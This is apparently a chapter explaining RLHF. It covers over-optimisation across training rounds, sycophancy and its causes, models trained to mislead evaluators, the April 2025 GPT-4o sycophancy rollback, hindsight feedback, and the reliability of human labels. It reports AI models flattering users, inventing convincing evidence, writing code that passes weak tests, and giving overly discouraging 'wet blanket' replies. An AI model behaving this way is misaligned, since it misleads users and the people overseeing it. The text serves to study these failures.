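### Collecting fresh labels

New comparisons of the current policy's replies help because they concentrate on the errors the policy has started to exploit. In the three-reply example, reply 3 faces a different reply in 18% of random pairs from the reference model and 45% of random pairs from the policy trained at β = 0.5. Labellers therefore need to make far fewer comparisons for the next reward model to learn that reply 3 is bad.

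If the developer divides the same total distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, the final gold score rises by an estimated βd log k under Gao and colleagues' formula, assuming the constants stay the same from round to round. Each doubling of the number of rounds then adds the same amount.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes experiments that ran four rounds of RLHF on small models, with a gold model as the labeller. With only one round, the gold score eventually fell below its starting level, but with four it stayed above that level even when the policy moved far from its starting point. Most methods gained little after the third round, and none that the researchers tried fully eliminated over-optimisation.

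Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the newest ones, so old comparisons are still of some use after the policy has changed. Restarting the policy from the supervised fine-tuned model each round was also safer, because policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover once they had over-optimised, even with a better reward model.

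If a developer can afford more labels, Wolf and colleagues' results favour buying them over several rounds and keeping the labels from every round. But new labels only bring the reward model closer to the labellers' choices, so they can't correct a mistake that the labellers keep making.

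## When people approve of replies that do not serve them

A reward model can predict people's approval perfectly and still train a chat model to behave badly, because people sometimes approve of replies that are wrong or bad for them. Unlike over-optimisation, this failure doesn't come from the reward model's mistakes, so a more accurate reward model doesn't prevent it.

The best-known example is sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Suppose users state a false belief, and the reference model agrees with them 30% of the time. If 60% of labellers prefer a reply that agrees to one that corrects the user, the Bradley-Terry model gives the agreeing reply a reward 0.41 higher. The best policy under the standard objective then agrees 39% of the time at β = 1 and 96% of the time at β = 0.1, even though the reward model matches the labellers'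 preferences exactly.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this idealised case, with unlimited comparisons and exact optimisation, and attributes sycophancy to the preferences rather than to a failure of reward modelling. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), discussing this line of work, explains that for sycophancy to start rising, the starting model's replies that endorse the user's view must earn a higher average reward than its other replies.

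### Sycophancy in the chat models of 2023

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five now-obsolete assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When the researchers replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. If a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer at the start, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

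To find out whether human preferences encouraged this, they took 15,000 of Bai and colleagues' published helpfulness comparisons and had GPT-4 label each pair of replies on 23 features, such as which was more truthful. A simple statistical model predicted the human labellers' choices from these features with 71.3% accuracy, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Matching the user's views was among the most predictive features. But no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6%, and the human labellers also favoured truthful replies.

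A second experiment used 266 common misconceptions. The reward model for Claude 2, trained on human and AI judgements, scored a sycophantic reply above a simple correction 95% of the time. This overstates the problem, because the correction included no explanation, while the sycophantic reply was the one that another reward model scored as most persuasive out of 4,096 attempts. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

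Crowdworkers also preferred corrections with explanations overall, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. They had no internet access, so they could not check the facts. They also didn't necessarily believe the misconceptions, and a user who did might be harder to persuade.

Using this reward model had mixed effects. In some tests, the user asked for an analysis of a poem that they had credited to the wrong poet. The chat model was less likely to repeat the mistake when the reward model picked the best of up to 32 replies, but more likely to repeat it after reinforcement learning. The chat model was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so Sharma and colleagues attribute only part of its sycophancy to human preferences.

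### Wrong answers that look right

A model can also win undeserved approval by making its errors hard to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with 7 billion parameters on two tasks with known answers. These models are small and dated by today's standards. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five paid evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. Evaluators earned more for correct decisions.

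| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chat preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

RLHF barely changed how often the models were right. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so the change in that column must come from how the model presented its wrong answers. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

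Before RLHF, the reading model sometimes started by defending one answer and finished by defending the other. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, the evaluator cited economic statistics the model had made up as a reason to agree. Programs also became harder to read after RLHF, so the students had to rely on tests they wrote themselves. One faulty program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58% for the version from before RLHF.

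On the programming task, evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they did not become lazier. However, the time limits were severe. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which few people could read in three minutes, so evaluators had to rely on the model's argument. More time would probably have reduced the errors.

The programming experiment also used a proxy for human feedback. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements to train a reward model for code, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. They had noticed that evaluators mostly wrote simple tests. When they rewarded correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem was the reward, not reinforcement learning itself.

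### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI reported that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes favour agreeable replies, so the ratings probably made the shift towards sycophancy larger.

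Most checks before launch were encouraging. Offline evaluations, which test the model on prepared datasets, generally looked good. In A/B tests, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their choices between replies and how much they used the product. These users seemed to like the new version.

The warning came from expert testers. Some were concerned about the change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed that risk for some time, and the Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, but no evaluation used for launch decisions measured it. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the favourable numbers and launched the model because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

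The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night the company changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

In its first statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Its fuller account on 2 May promised several changes to how it approves updates:

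- Problems with behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a launch even if the A/B tests look good.
- The tests before deployment will include sycophancy.
- Hands-on testing will count for more, and some updates will go to volunteers first.
- OpenAI will announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

User approval had been both part of the reward and the deciding test, so a taste for flattery could distort both, as a taste for long replies can. In the false-belief example, the policy that agrees 96% of the time would beat the reference model in about 57% of comparisons, and testing it on more users would only make that result more certain. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) had warned two years earlier that when human approval supplies both the training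 signal and the evaluation signal, the failures of the two will be correlated.

The expert testers were probably more useful because they knew the Model Spec well and judged whether the model followed it, as well as whether they liked the model. It is less clear how much the thumbs ratings were to blame. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and its account doesn't mention retraining the model without those ratings.

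### Measurements since then

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on requests for personal advice. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, using only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

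In one experiment from a preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or a more critical one. Those who talked to the sycophantic model came away about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. Training a model on those ratings would reward replies that made people less willing to repair the relationship.

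*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports more reassuring results from a study of 1,500 people and 30 decisions, such as how to invest or how much money to share. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot. It offered 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. Even so, the choices of people with opposite leanings were 0.22 standard deviations closer together when they had talked to the chatbot than when they had not. A version prompted to be even more sycophantic reduced this effect, and participants found it less useful and less enjoyable.

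These findings are compatible. Cheng and colleagues compared a model about as sycophantic as commercial ones with a more critical model, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared a typical model with an unusually flattering one. People may like roughly as much validation as current models give, and dislike much less or much more. If so, training on approval would not produce extreme flattery, but it could still produce more validation than is good for someone deciding whether to apologise. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent their opening questions to 102 other models and found no sign that newer ones were more sycophantic.

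Recent models differ widely in how often they agree with users when they should push back. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, wrote 3,298 messages designed to elicit such agreement and tested them on 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, which newer models have since overtaken. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised the rate by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases of 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Because the messages were designed to elicit agreement, these rates are probably much higher than in ordinary use.

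Developers can reduce sycophancy from one version to the next, but they may overcorrect. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more likely to give "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising.

Sycophancy scores from different tests are hard to compare. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that rephrasing a user's assertion as a question substantially changes measured sycophancy. It also cites evidence that researchers often use automated judges without checking them against people's perceptions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked their judge against human labels, and it matched the majority label on 92% of 299 examples.

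### How far human preferences are to blame

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also measured how often people prefer the more agreeable of two replies. In Anthropic's 2022 comparisons, people preferred the more agreeable reply 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. In the remaining comparisons, the two replies were equally agreeable. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare replies from two models, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries designed to capture diverse values.

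The researchers consider these gaps small and note that they are often largest where agreement is appropriate, such as when the user is right. But small gaps can matter after training. Excluding ties, the more agreeable reply won 59% of Anthropic's comparisons, close to the 60% in the false-belief example. A reward model trained mostly on examples where the user is right could also learn to reward agreement in general.

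How much people favour agreeable replies seems to depend heavily on how developers collect their judgements. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators leaned against it by 2.3 points. The datasets differ in their prompts, people and instructions, so it is unclear which of these matters most.

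Replacing people with an automated judge doesn't necessarily remove the pressure to agree with users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading criteria for 20 values that seemed likely to cause trouble, such as supportiveness and social harmony. The criteria for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. A small model trained on such criteria agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the criteria favoured the opposite values.

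Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that most sycophancy arises before preference training. They ran three sycophancy tests on three open models (OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3) after each training stage. After supervised fine-tuning, every model already scored at least 92% as high as it did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. One of the largest later increases came after preference training, in the stage that used verifiable rewards, when OLMo 3's score on a test of agreeing with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%.

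This is good evidence that developers cannot fix sycophancy by changing preference data alone, but weaker evidence that human preferences do not contribute to it. All three models were trained with direct preference optimisation or a similar method, and none had a reward based on thumbs ratings from millions of users. Developers also often use existing chat models to write the examples for supervised fine-tuning, which could pass on sycophancy that those models learned from preferences.

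### Asking for feedback after the consequences

Someone who rates advice at the end of a conversation is partly guessing how it will turn out. If a shopping assistant wrongly says that a television has 8K resolution, the customer may leave happy and regret the purchase later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose collecting the rating after the evaluator has seen the outcome. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and sometimes unethical, so a language model simulates the user's decision and its result, and the evaluator rates the conversation after seeing them. They call this reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS).

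Their main test was a shop with three versions of each product. The chatbot could see every product's features, but the customer had to ask about them. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that did not meet the customer's requirement scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Training on immediate ratings raised customers' satisfaction but worsened their outcomes, and the model learned to claim features that the products didn't have. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction and outcomes improved together.

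The researchers then had 200 people each shop with one of two trained models. Participants rated the conversation, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the conversation again.

| | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Outcome score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
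| Share who regretted buying | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the first row would see almost no difference between the models and would slightly favour the one that misled its customers.

Hindsight removes the incentive to mislead because a false claim about a television changes what the customer expects but not what the simulated television can do. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the simulation contains errors, provided that the chatbot's reply can't influence those errors. But an inaccurate simulation can still teach a model to give bad advice. If apologies never repair friendships in the simulation, the model will learn not to recommend them.

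The shop was an easy case because a table recorded whether each product met the requirement. A language model also simulated the customers and evaluators during training, so the experiment did not train on human feedback, although it did test people's reactions to the trained models. The results of advice about careers or relationships may take years to appear and depend on many other things, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that such cases will need more complex simulations.

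### Is the problem fundamental?

Casper and colleagues divide the problems of RLHF into tractable ones, which better methods could solve, and fundamental ones, which cannot be fully overcome without a method that is no longer RLHF. They acknowledge that the boundary between the two is not sharp.

They class models' pandering to evaluators' biases as a tractable problem. But they consider it a fundamental problem that people can be misled, because a reward based on approval gives the model an incentive to exploit any difference between what is good and what people rate highly. They also consider it fundamental that people judge difficult work poorly. In one study they cite, evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries.

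Developers may be able to manage the problem by improving what they ask and measure. Sharma and colleagues made Claude 2's reward model favour less sycophantic replies just by adding a request for truthfulness to the conversation it scored. Hindsight feedback offers a longer-term signal. Targeted tests can catch sycophancy before launch. The lowest sycophancy rates that Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured suggest that a model can avoid unjustified agreement almost entirely, at least on their test.

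This case seems strong for sycophancy. A tester can write a prompt in which the user is plainly wrong, see whether the model agrees, and block the launch if it does. Such measures work by adding something other than immediate approval, so they don't refute Casper and colleagues' claim about approval-based training. Developers already combine several kinds of reward and have little reason to care whether the result still counts as RLHF.

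Persuasive errors are harder to manage. Wen and colleagues could measure them because they already knew the right answers, but nobody can build the same test for a question that no evaluator can answer reliably. Giving evaluators more time or better instructions helps only if it lets them find the error. Casper and colleagues recommend combining safeguards that fail in different ways, but warn that these may be hard to find because many of RLHF's problems also affect the alternatives.

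## How far human judgements agree and can be reproduced

Suppose two labellers compare two summaries of a medical article and both choose the first. They agree, but a developer who relies on their choice also needs to know whether it is consistent over time, reproducible and valid. It is consistent over time if each labeller would make the same choice next month. It is reproducible if another team, repeating the evaluation with new labellers, would get the same result. It is valid if it measures what the developer meant to measure. If the developer wanted the more accurate summary and the labellers picked the one that read better, their choice isn't valid.

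Human judgements can be consistent and reproducible without measuring what the developer asked about. For example, two people who always pick the longer reply will agree with each other, make the same choices next month and give the same result if the study is repeated, even if the developer asked them to judge accuracy.

### Agreement rates and Cohen's kappa

The agreement rate is the share of comparisons on which two judges pick the same reply. Two people who choose at random between two replies will still agree about half the time, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

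κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Chance agreement depends on how often each judge gives each answer. Suppose two people check 100 replies for harmful content. Each flags ten, including five that both flag. They agree on those five and on the 85 that neither flagged, so their agreement rate is 90%. But two people who each flagged 10% of replies at random would agree 82% of the time (1% flagged by both and 81% by neither). Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

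If two labellers agree on 72% of comparisons and would agree on 50% by chance, their kappa is 0.44. The 90% agreement on whether replies were harmful is much higher than 72%, but most of it would be expected by chance because harmful replies were rare.

The best-known figures from RLHF projects are for choices between two replies:

| Judges | Agreement rate | Kappa if chance agreement is 50% |
|---|---|---|
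| Researchers with each other, on summaries (Stiennon and colleagues) | 73% | 0.46 |
| Labellers with researchers, on summaries (Stiennon and colleagues) | 77% | 0.54 |
| InstructGPT's training labellers with each other (Ouyang and colleagues) | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| InstructGPT's held-out labellers with each other (Ouyang and colleagues) | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| Anthropic's crowdworkers with its researchers (Bai and colleagues) | About 63% | 0.26 |

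The two summarisation figures come from pairs of summaries written by the same small model, and exclude pairs on which either judge had no preference. Labellers seem to have agreed with the researchers more often than the researchers agreed with each other, but the margins of error are too wide to be sure. The researchers had trained the labellers to match the researchers' judgements, so the 77% agreement between the two groups partly reflects that training.

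InstructGPT's held-out labellers, who produced no training data, agreed with each other slightly more often than the training labellers did, even though they had not taken the screening test that the training labellers passed. This is a reason not to assume that screening raises agreement, but it doesn't prove that screening was useless, since the two groups may have compared different replies. The reward models predicted the training labellers' choices with 72.4% accuracy, which is about how often those labellers agreed with each other.

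Anthropic's lower figure is probably due to how it collected the data. It did not select crowdworkers for agreement with its researchers, and it mostly let the workers decide which criteria to use. The conversations were also open-ended, whereas everyone who judges a summary can check it against the same post.

More recent figures are in a similar range. In *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025), groups of three people compared interfaces that AI systems generated in response to a query. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two judges), was 0.525. All 428 participants were native English speakers in the United States with a degree, a job and experience of chatbots, so a more varied group might have agreed less.

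Agreement can be modest even when the questions are largely factual. For *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), academics read research papers and recorded details such as how many people had labelled the data and whether they were paid. The academics' agreement was 0.585 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, even though they worked in the field and had held pilot sessions to settle the definitions.

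### What a majority vote can recover

A simple model shows how much error an agreement rate implies. Assume every comparison has a better reply, and each labeller independently picks it with probability p. Two labellers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

p² + (1 − p)².

In Stiennon and colleagues' training data, labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time. If each labeller independently picks the better summary with the same probability p, two labellers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Setting this equal to 0.72 gives p ≈ 0.83, so each labeller would pick the better summary about five times in six.

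Suppose three labellers vote, and each is right with probability p = 0.83, independently of the others. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are, which has probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or about 0.92. Using three votes instead of one therefore cuts the error rate from 17% to 8%.

Nobody can observe that improvement directly, because the researcher who checks the votes also makes mistakes. If the researcher is right 83% of the time too, the majority and the researcher agree with probability 0.92 × 0.83 + 0.08 × 0.17, or about 78%. Stiennon and colleagues observed 77% when they took the majority of three labellers, up from 72% with one. (This is a separate result from the 77% in the table, which is for single labellers on a different set of comparisons.)

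With five labellers, the predicted agreement with the researcher is 81%. It cannot exceed 83%, because even a perfect judge would disagree with the researcher whenever the researcher was wrong. The same limit applies to a reward model that developers test against single human labels.

The close match between 78% and 77% is encouraging but doesn't prove the model right, partly because the formula gives the same agreement rate if p is 0.17. Labellers who pick the worse reply five times in six, perhaps because they are all swayed by the same confident tone, agree exactly as often as labellers who pick the better one that often.

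The model also treats every comparison as equally difficult. Suppose instead that 44% of comparisons are so easy that everyone gets them right, and the other 56% are toss-ups. Agreement is again 72%, but a majority of three labellers would still match a researcher only 72% of the time, because a majority vote on a toss-up is still a toss-up. The observed rise to 77% rules out this extreme case, but difficulty does vary. Stiennon and colleagues report agreement rates from about 65%, for the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons, to about 85%, for the most proficient on the easiest.

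In one difficult comparison, labellers chose between two summaries of a post by someone anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without a mother. The first summary covered more of the post but wrongly said that the writer was having doubts about trying on dresses. The second was accurate but mentioned only the fear of crying and offending the future mother-in-law. Four labellers chose the first and three chose the second. Neither group was clearly mistaken, because the choice depends on how much accuracy matters compared with coverage.

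Differences of taste can produce the same figures as mistakes. Suppose nobody makes mistakes, but on each comparison 17% of labellers and researchers prefer a different response from the rest. Two labellers still agree 72% of the time, and a majority of three still matches a researcher 78% of the time. The 8% "error rate" is then the chance that at least two of the three labellers have the less common preference.

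Asking labellers to judge the same comparison twice would help to show whether they disagree with each other because of random slips or firm differences of taste. They would repeat their choice 72% of the time if all the disagreement came from random slips, and every time if it all came from firm differences of taste.

### One labeller over time

Stiennon and colleagues checked whether their labellers' standards as a group drifted over time. Most batches included some comparisons between the same early model's summaries and human-written ones, and the researchers tracked how often labellers preferred each. This rate stayed roughly constant, so they found no sign of drift. Individual labellers could still have been inconsistent, since their changes may have cancelled out.

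People often change their own ratings. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites research on recommendation systems in which 65% of users changed a rating when asked again after a short interval. Ratings of very good or very bad items were more stable than those in the middle. This matters when developers compare two strong chat models, because few of the replies are obviously terrible.

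Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested consistency in two datasets of human feedback. One was PRISM, which contains ratings of chatbot replies by 1,500 people in 75 countries. They found 683 cases in which the same person had rated nearly identical exchanges, and in 20% of them the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

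They also report that the typical PRISM participant was inconsistent on 56% of such cases. Since the overall rate was 20%, the less consistent people must have contributed relatively few cases, so their individual rates are rough. Participants also saw replies from several models side by side, and a greeting's score may depend on the replies next to it. Even so, it is hard to explain a range from 10 to 100 as a considered judgement.

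In the other dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful various requests were. The researchers identified three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent in meaning but worded differently. In 17% of cases, a person's ratings of the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One participant gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a similar request in different technical language. Because there were only three pairs, a single confusing phrase could account for much of the 17%.

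### Repeating whole studies

A study can be reproducible even when its labellers often disagree, because individual errors partly cancel out over many judgements. High agreement also doesn't guarantee reproducibility, since two colleagues may agree on most items while two people from another university agree on different answers.

ReproHum, a project involving laboratories in many countries, set out to measure reproducibility in natural language processing, which includes machine translation, summarisation and chatbots. It first needed studies that someone could repeat. In *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) started with 177 papers from 2018 to 2022 that mentioned human evaluation and participants. They removed papers without a suitable evaluation, and those whose evaluations needed specialists such as doctors or over $2,000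 in payments to evaluators.

Fewer than 5% of the 116 remaining papers had enough public information for others to repeat the evaluation. In 59 of them, the researchers couldn't tell how many evaluators took part, and in 37 they couldn't tell what kind of people the evaluators were. The evaluators' instructions and training, and the texts they judged, were often missing too.

The researchers then emailed the papers' authors. Only 39% replied, even after reminders, and the researchers got enough information to continue with just 20 papers. Graduate students had run many of the original experiments and had since moved on without keeping the files. Some company researchers could not share their materials for business reasons.

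The sample could have been unusually bad, so the project's leaders checked 20 more randomly chosen papers. *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) reports that both the texts people judged and the form they filled in were public for only one of these papers.

Having an experiment's details often revealed further problems. In *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP*, Thomson, Reiter and Belz (2024) found flaws in every experiment they had selected for repetition, so repeating the experiments exactly would also repeat their mistakes. The flaws included code that loaded the wrong system's outputs, items that were meant to be shuffled but weren't, and published figures that made a system look better or worse than it was. One team barred people who failed an attention check from further work but kept the answers they had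 already given.

The results of the repeats vary widely. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, report eight new repeats of six earlier experiments. In one of the six, two evaluators checked computer-generated definitions of scientific terms for factual errors. The table gives the share of definitions in which both evaluators found an error.

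| System | Original study | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| SVM | 16% | 57% |
| GeDi | 33% | 51% |
| DExperts | 67% | 54% |

The system with the fewest errors in the original study had the most in the repeat. Each study used only two evaluators, so one unusually strict or lenient person could change the result.

Another experiment asked people which of two paraphrases was closer in meaning to the original text. Two laboratories repeated it with 120 evaluators each, and both ranked all four systems in the same order as the original study. When a third experiment, on questions and answers about children's stories, was repeated, the average readability scores fell by between 0.6 and 0.9 points on a five-point scale, but the ranking stayed the same. The original and repeat studies therefore agree on which system was best, but not on whether its questions were readable enough for children.

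The researchers compared experiments using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of a system's scores across studies as a percentage of their average, corrected for small samples. They consider values up to about 10 good and values above about 30 poor. Of the 26 sets of results from 2023 to 2025, eight were at 10 or below, 13 were between 10 and 30, and five were above 30.

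Evaluations tended to be more reproducible when they used more people or offered few possible answers. Relative judgements, such as choosing the better of two texts, had an average coefficient of 16, compared with 23 for direct ratings of single texts. The two least reproducible results came from asking people to count things, such as redundancies or factual errors. These patterns support the use of comparisons in RLHF, but they come from a small collection of very different studies rather than a controlled experiment. One comparison of two summarisation systems had only four evaluators per study, and its two repeats differed on which system was better.

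Most of these studies evaluated small, specialised systems that predate ChatGPT, often with a handful of evaluators, so their failure rates may not apply to a company that pays dozens of labellers to judge thousands of replies. Outsiders usually can't check whether they do. For example, InstructGPT's main evaluation used private customer prompts, so nobody outside OpenAI can repeat it in full.

Repeating human evaluations also shows little sign of becoming routine. ReproHum's own partners carried out all eight of the 2025 repeats, and the organisers expected that year's event to be the last in the series. Reporting has improved somewhat, according to Kunilovskaya and colleagues, who used a language model to extract details of 2,667 labelling tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. Papers often say how labellers were recruited and how many items they labelled. But many still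 leave out the labellers' training, pay and language skills, as well as agreement rates, especially when the purpose was to evaluate a model.

### Whether the answer measures what was meant

Standard instructions and full records make a study easier to repeat but don't improve a poorly chosen question. Elangovan and colleagues warn that people tend to judge text that is easy to read as more truthful, a halo effect in which an overall impression influences judgements of specific qualities. Of 19 papers they sampled from leading medical journals, nine used rating scales to assess whether a language model's answers were correct or complete. The researchers recommend breaking an answer into individual facts and checking each one, so that the quality of the writing has less influence.

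What people prefer may also differ from what helps them. Elangovan and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants liked a two-level computer menu better than a one-level menu, although they worked faster and made fewer errors with the one-level version. Similarly, someone may prefer one model's draft emails but spend longer correcting them than another's, so a developer who wants to know which model saves time has to measure how long people take.

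Labellers may also understand the question differently. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another easy to act on. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that repeating the question will not reveal this, because each person can apply their own meaning consistently. Developers need other methods, such as interviewing labellers about how they decided.

### What disagreement means

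Reward modelling usually treats disagreement as noise around a true preference. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, refine this by estimating how reliable each labeller is. Their algorithm alternates between estimating the right answer to each comparison from the labels and estimating each labeller's accuracy from those answers, until the estimates settle. Reliable labellers then count for more. Suppose one labeller is right 90% of the time, and two others, who are each right 60% of the time, disagree with them. The first labeller's choice still wins, because their vote gives odds of 9 to 1 for it, while the other two votes together give odds of only 2.25 to 1 against it.

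On the MultiPref dataset, this method classed 29% of comparisons as ties, compared with 12% under ordinary averaging. The researchers left ties out of training and gave less weight to comparisons on which reliable labellers disagreed. Models trained this way did better on 32 of 36 benchmark results, although many of the gains were small and automated judges did the scoring. The method gives low reliability scores to careless labellers, but also to careful ones whose preferences differ from most others'.

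If disagreement is noise, developers should collect several judgements of at least some comparisons and record which labeller made each one. Stiennon and colleagues knew that the majority of three judgements was more accurate than a single one, but they usually collected one per comparison to cover more comparisons.

People may also disagree because more than one answer is reasonable. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of when Malaysia became independent. Some people would say 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, and others 1963, when Malaya joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. A reward model that learns only the more popular answer treats the other as worse, even though that answer is historically meaningful to many Malaysians.

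In one study, 20 Malaysians judged replies to 107 prompts on locally sensitive subjects. Each prompt had three replies, and three participants separately marked each reply as acceptable or not. On 79% of prompts, at least two replies were acceptable to a majority. Choosing a single winner would hide this support. One of the three reply positions won on only 14 prompts but had majority support on 73.

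The 79% is weaker evidence of different cultural viewpoints than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all replies, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more replies with majority support. The written reasons are better evidence, since some participants defended a losing reply on coherent local or practical grounds. The study still shows that a forced choice can make one of two acceptable replies look bad. How much harm this does depends on the prompt. A model that always gives the winning reply satisfies everyone if everyone accepts both, but if each reply is acceptable to a different group, one group always gets a reply it doesn't accept.

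If disagreement reflects legitimate differences, developers should recruit people from the groups that will use the model and keep each person's answer, not only the majority's. They should also ask people for their reasons and let them accept several replies or reject them all.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some answers express no settled preference. Political scientists have known since the 1960s that people asked the same survey question months apart may give almost unrelated answers, because they have no opinion and make one up to be cooperative. Psychologists have also found that people construct preferences from whatever the question brings to mind. For example, people choose differently when a treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" than when it is described as having a "10% mortality rate".

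The researchers examined 44 cases in PRISM where the same person had given clearly different scores to identical exchanges. They classed 25 (57%) as having no underlying preference, 14 as preferences made up on the spot, four as signs of a confused or careless rater and one as a real but unsettled view. The classification relied heavily on what the exchange was about, so inconsistent ratings of greetings were almost certain to be classed as having no underlying preference. Because the cases were chosen for their inconsistency, the 57% does not apply to ratings in general.

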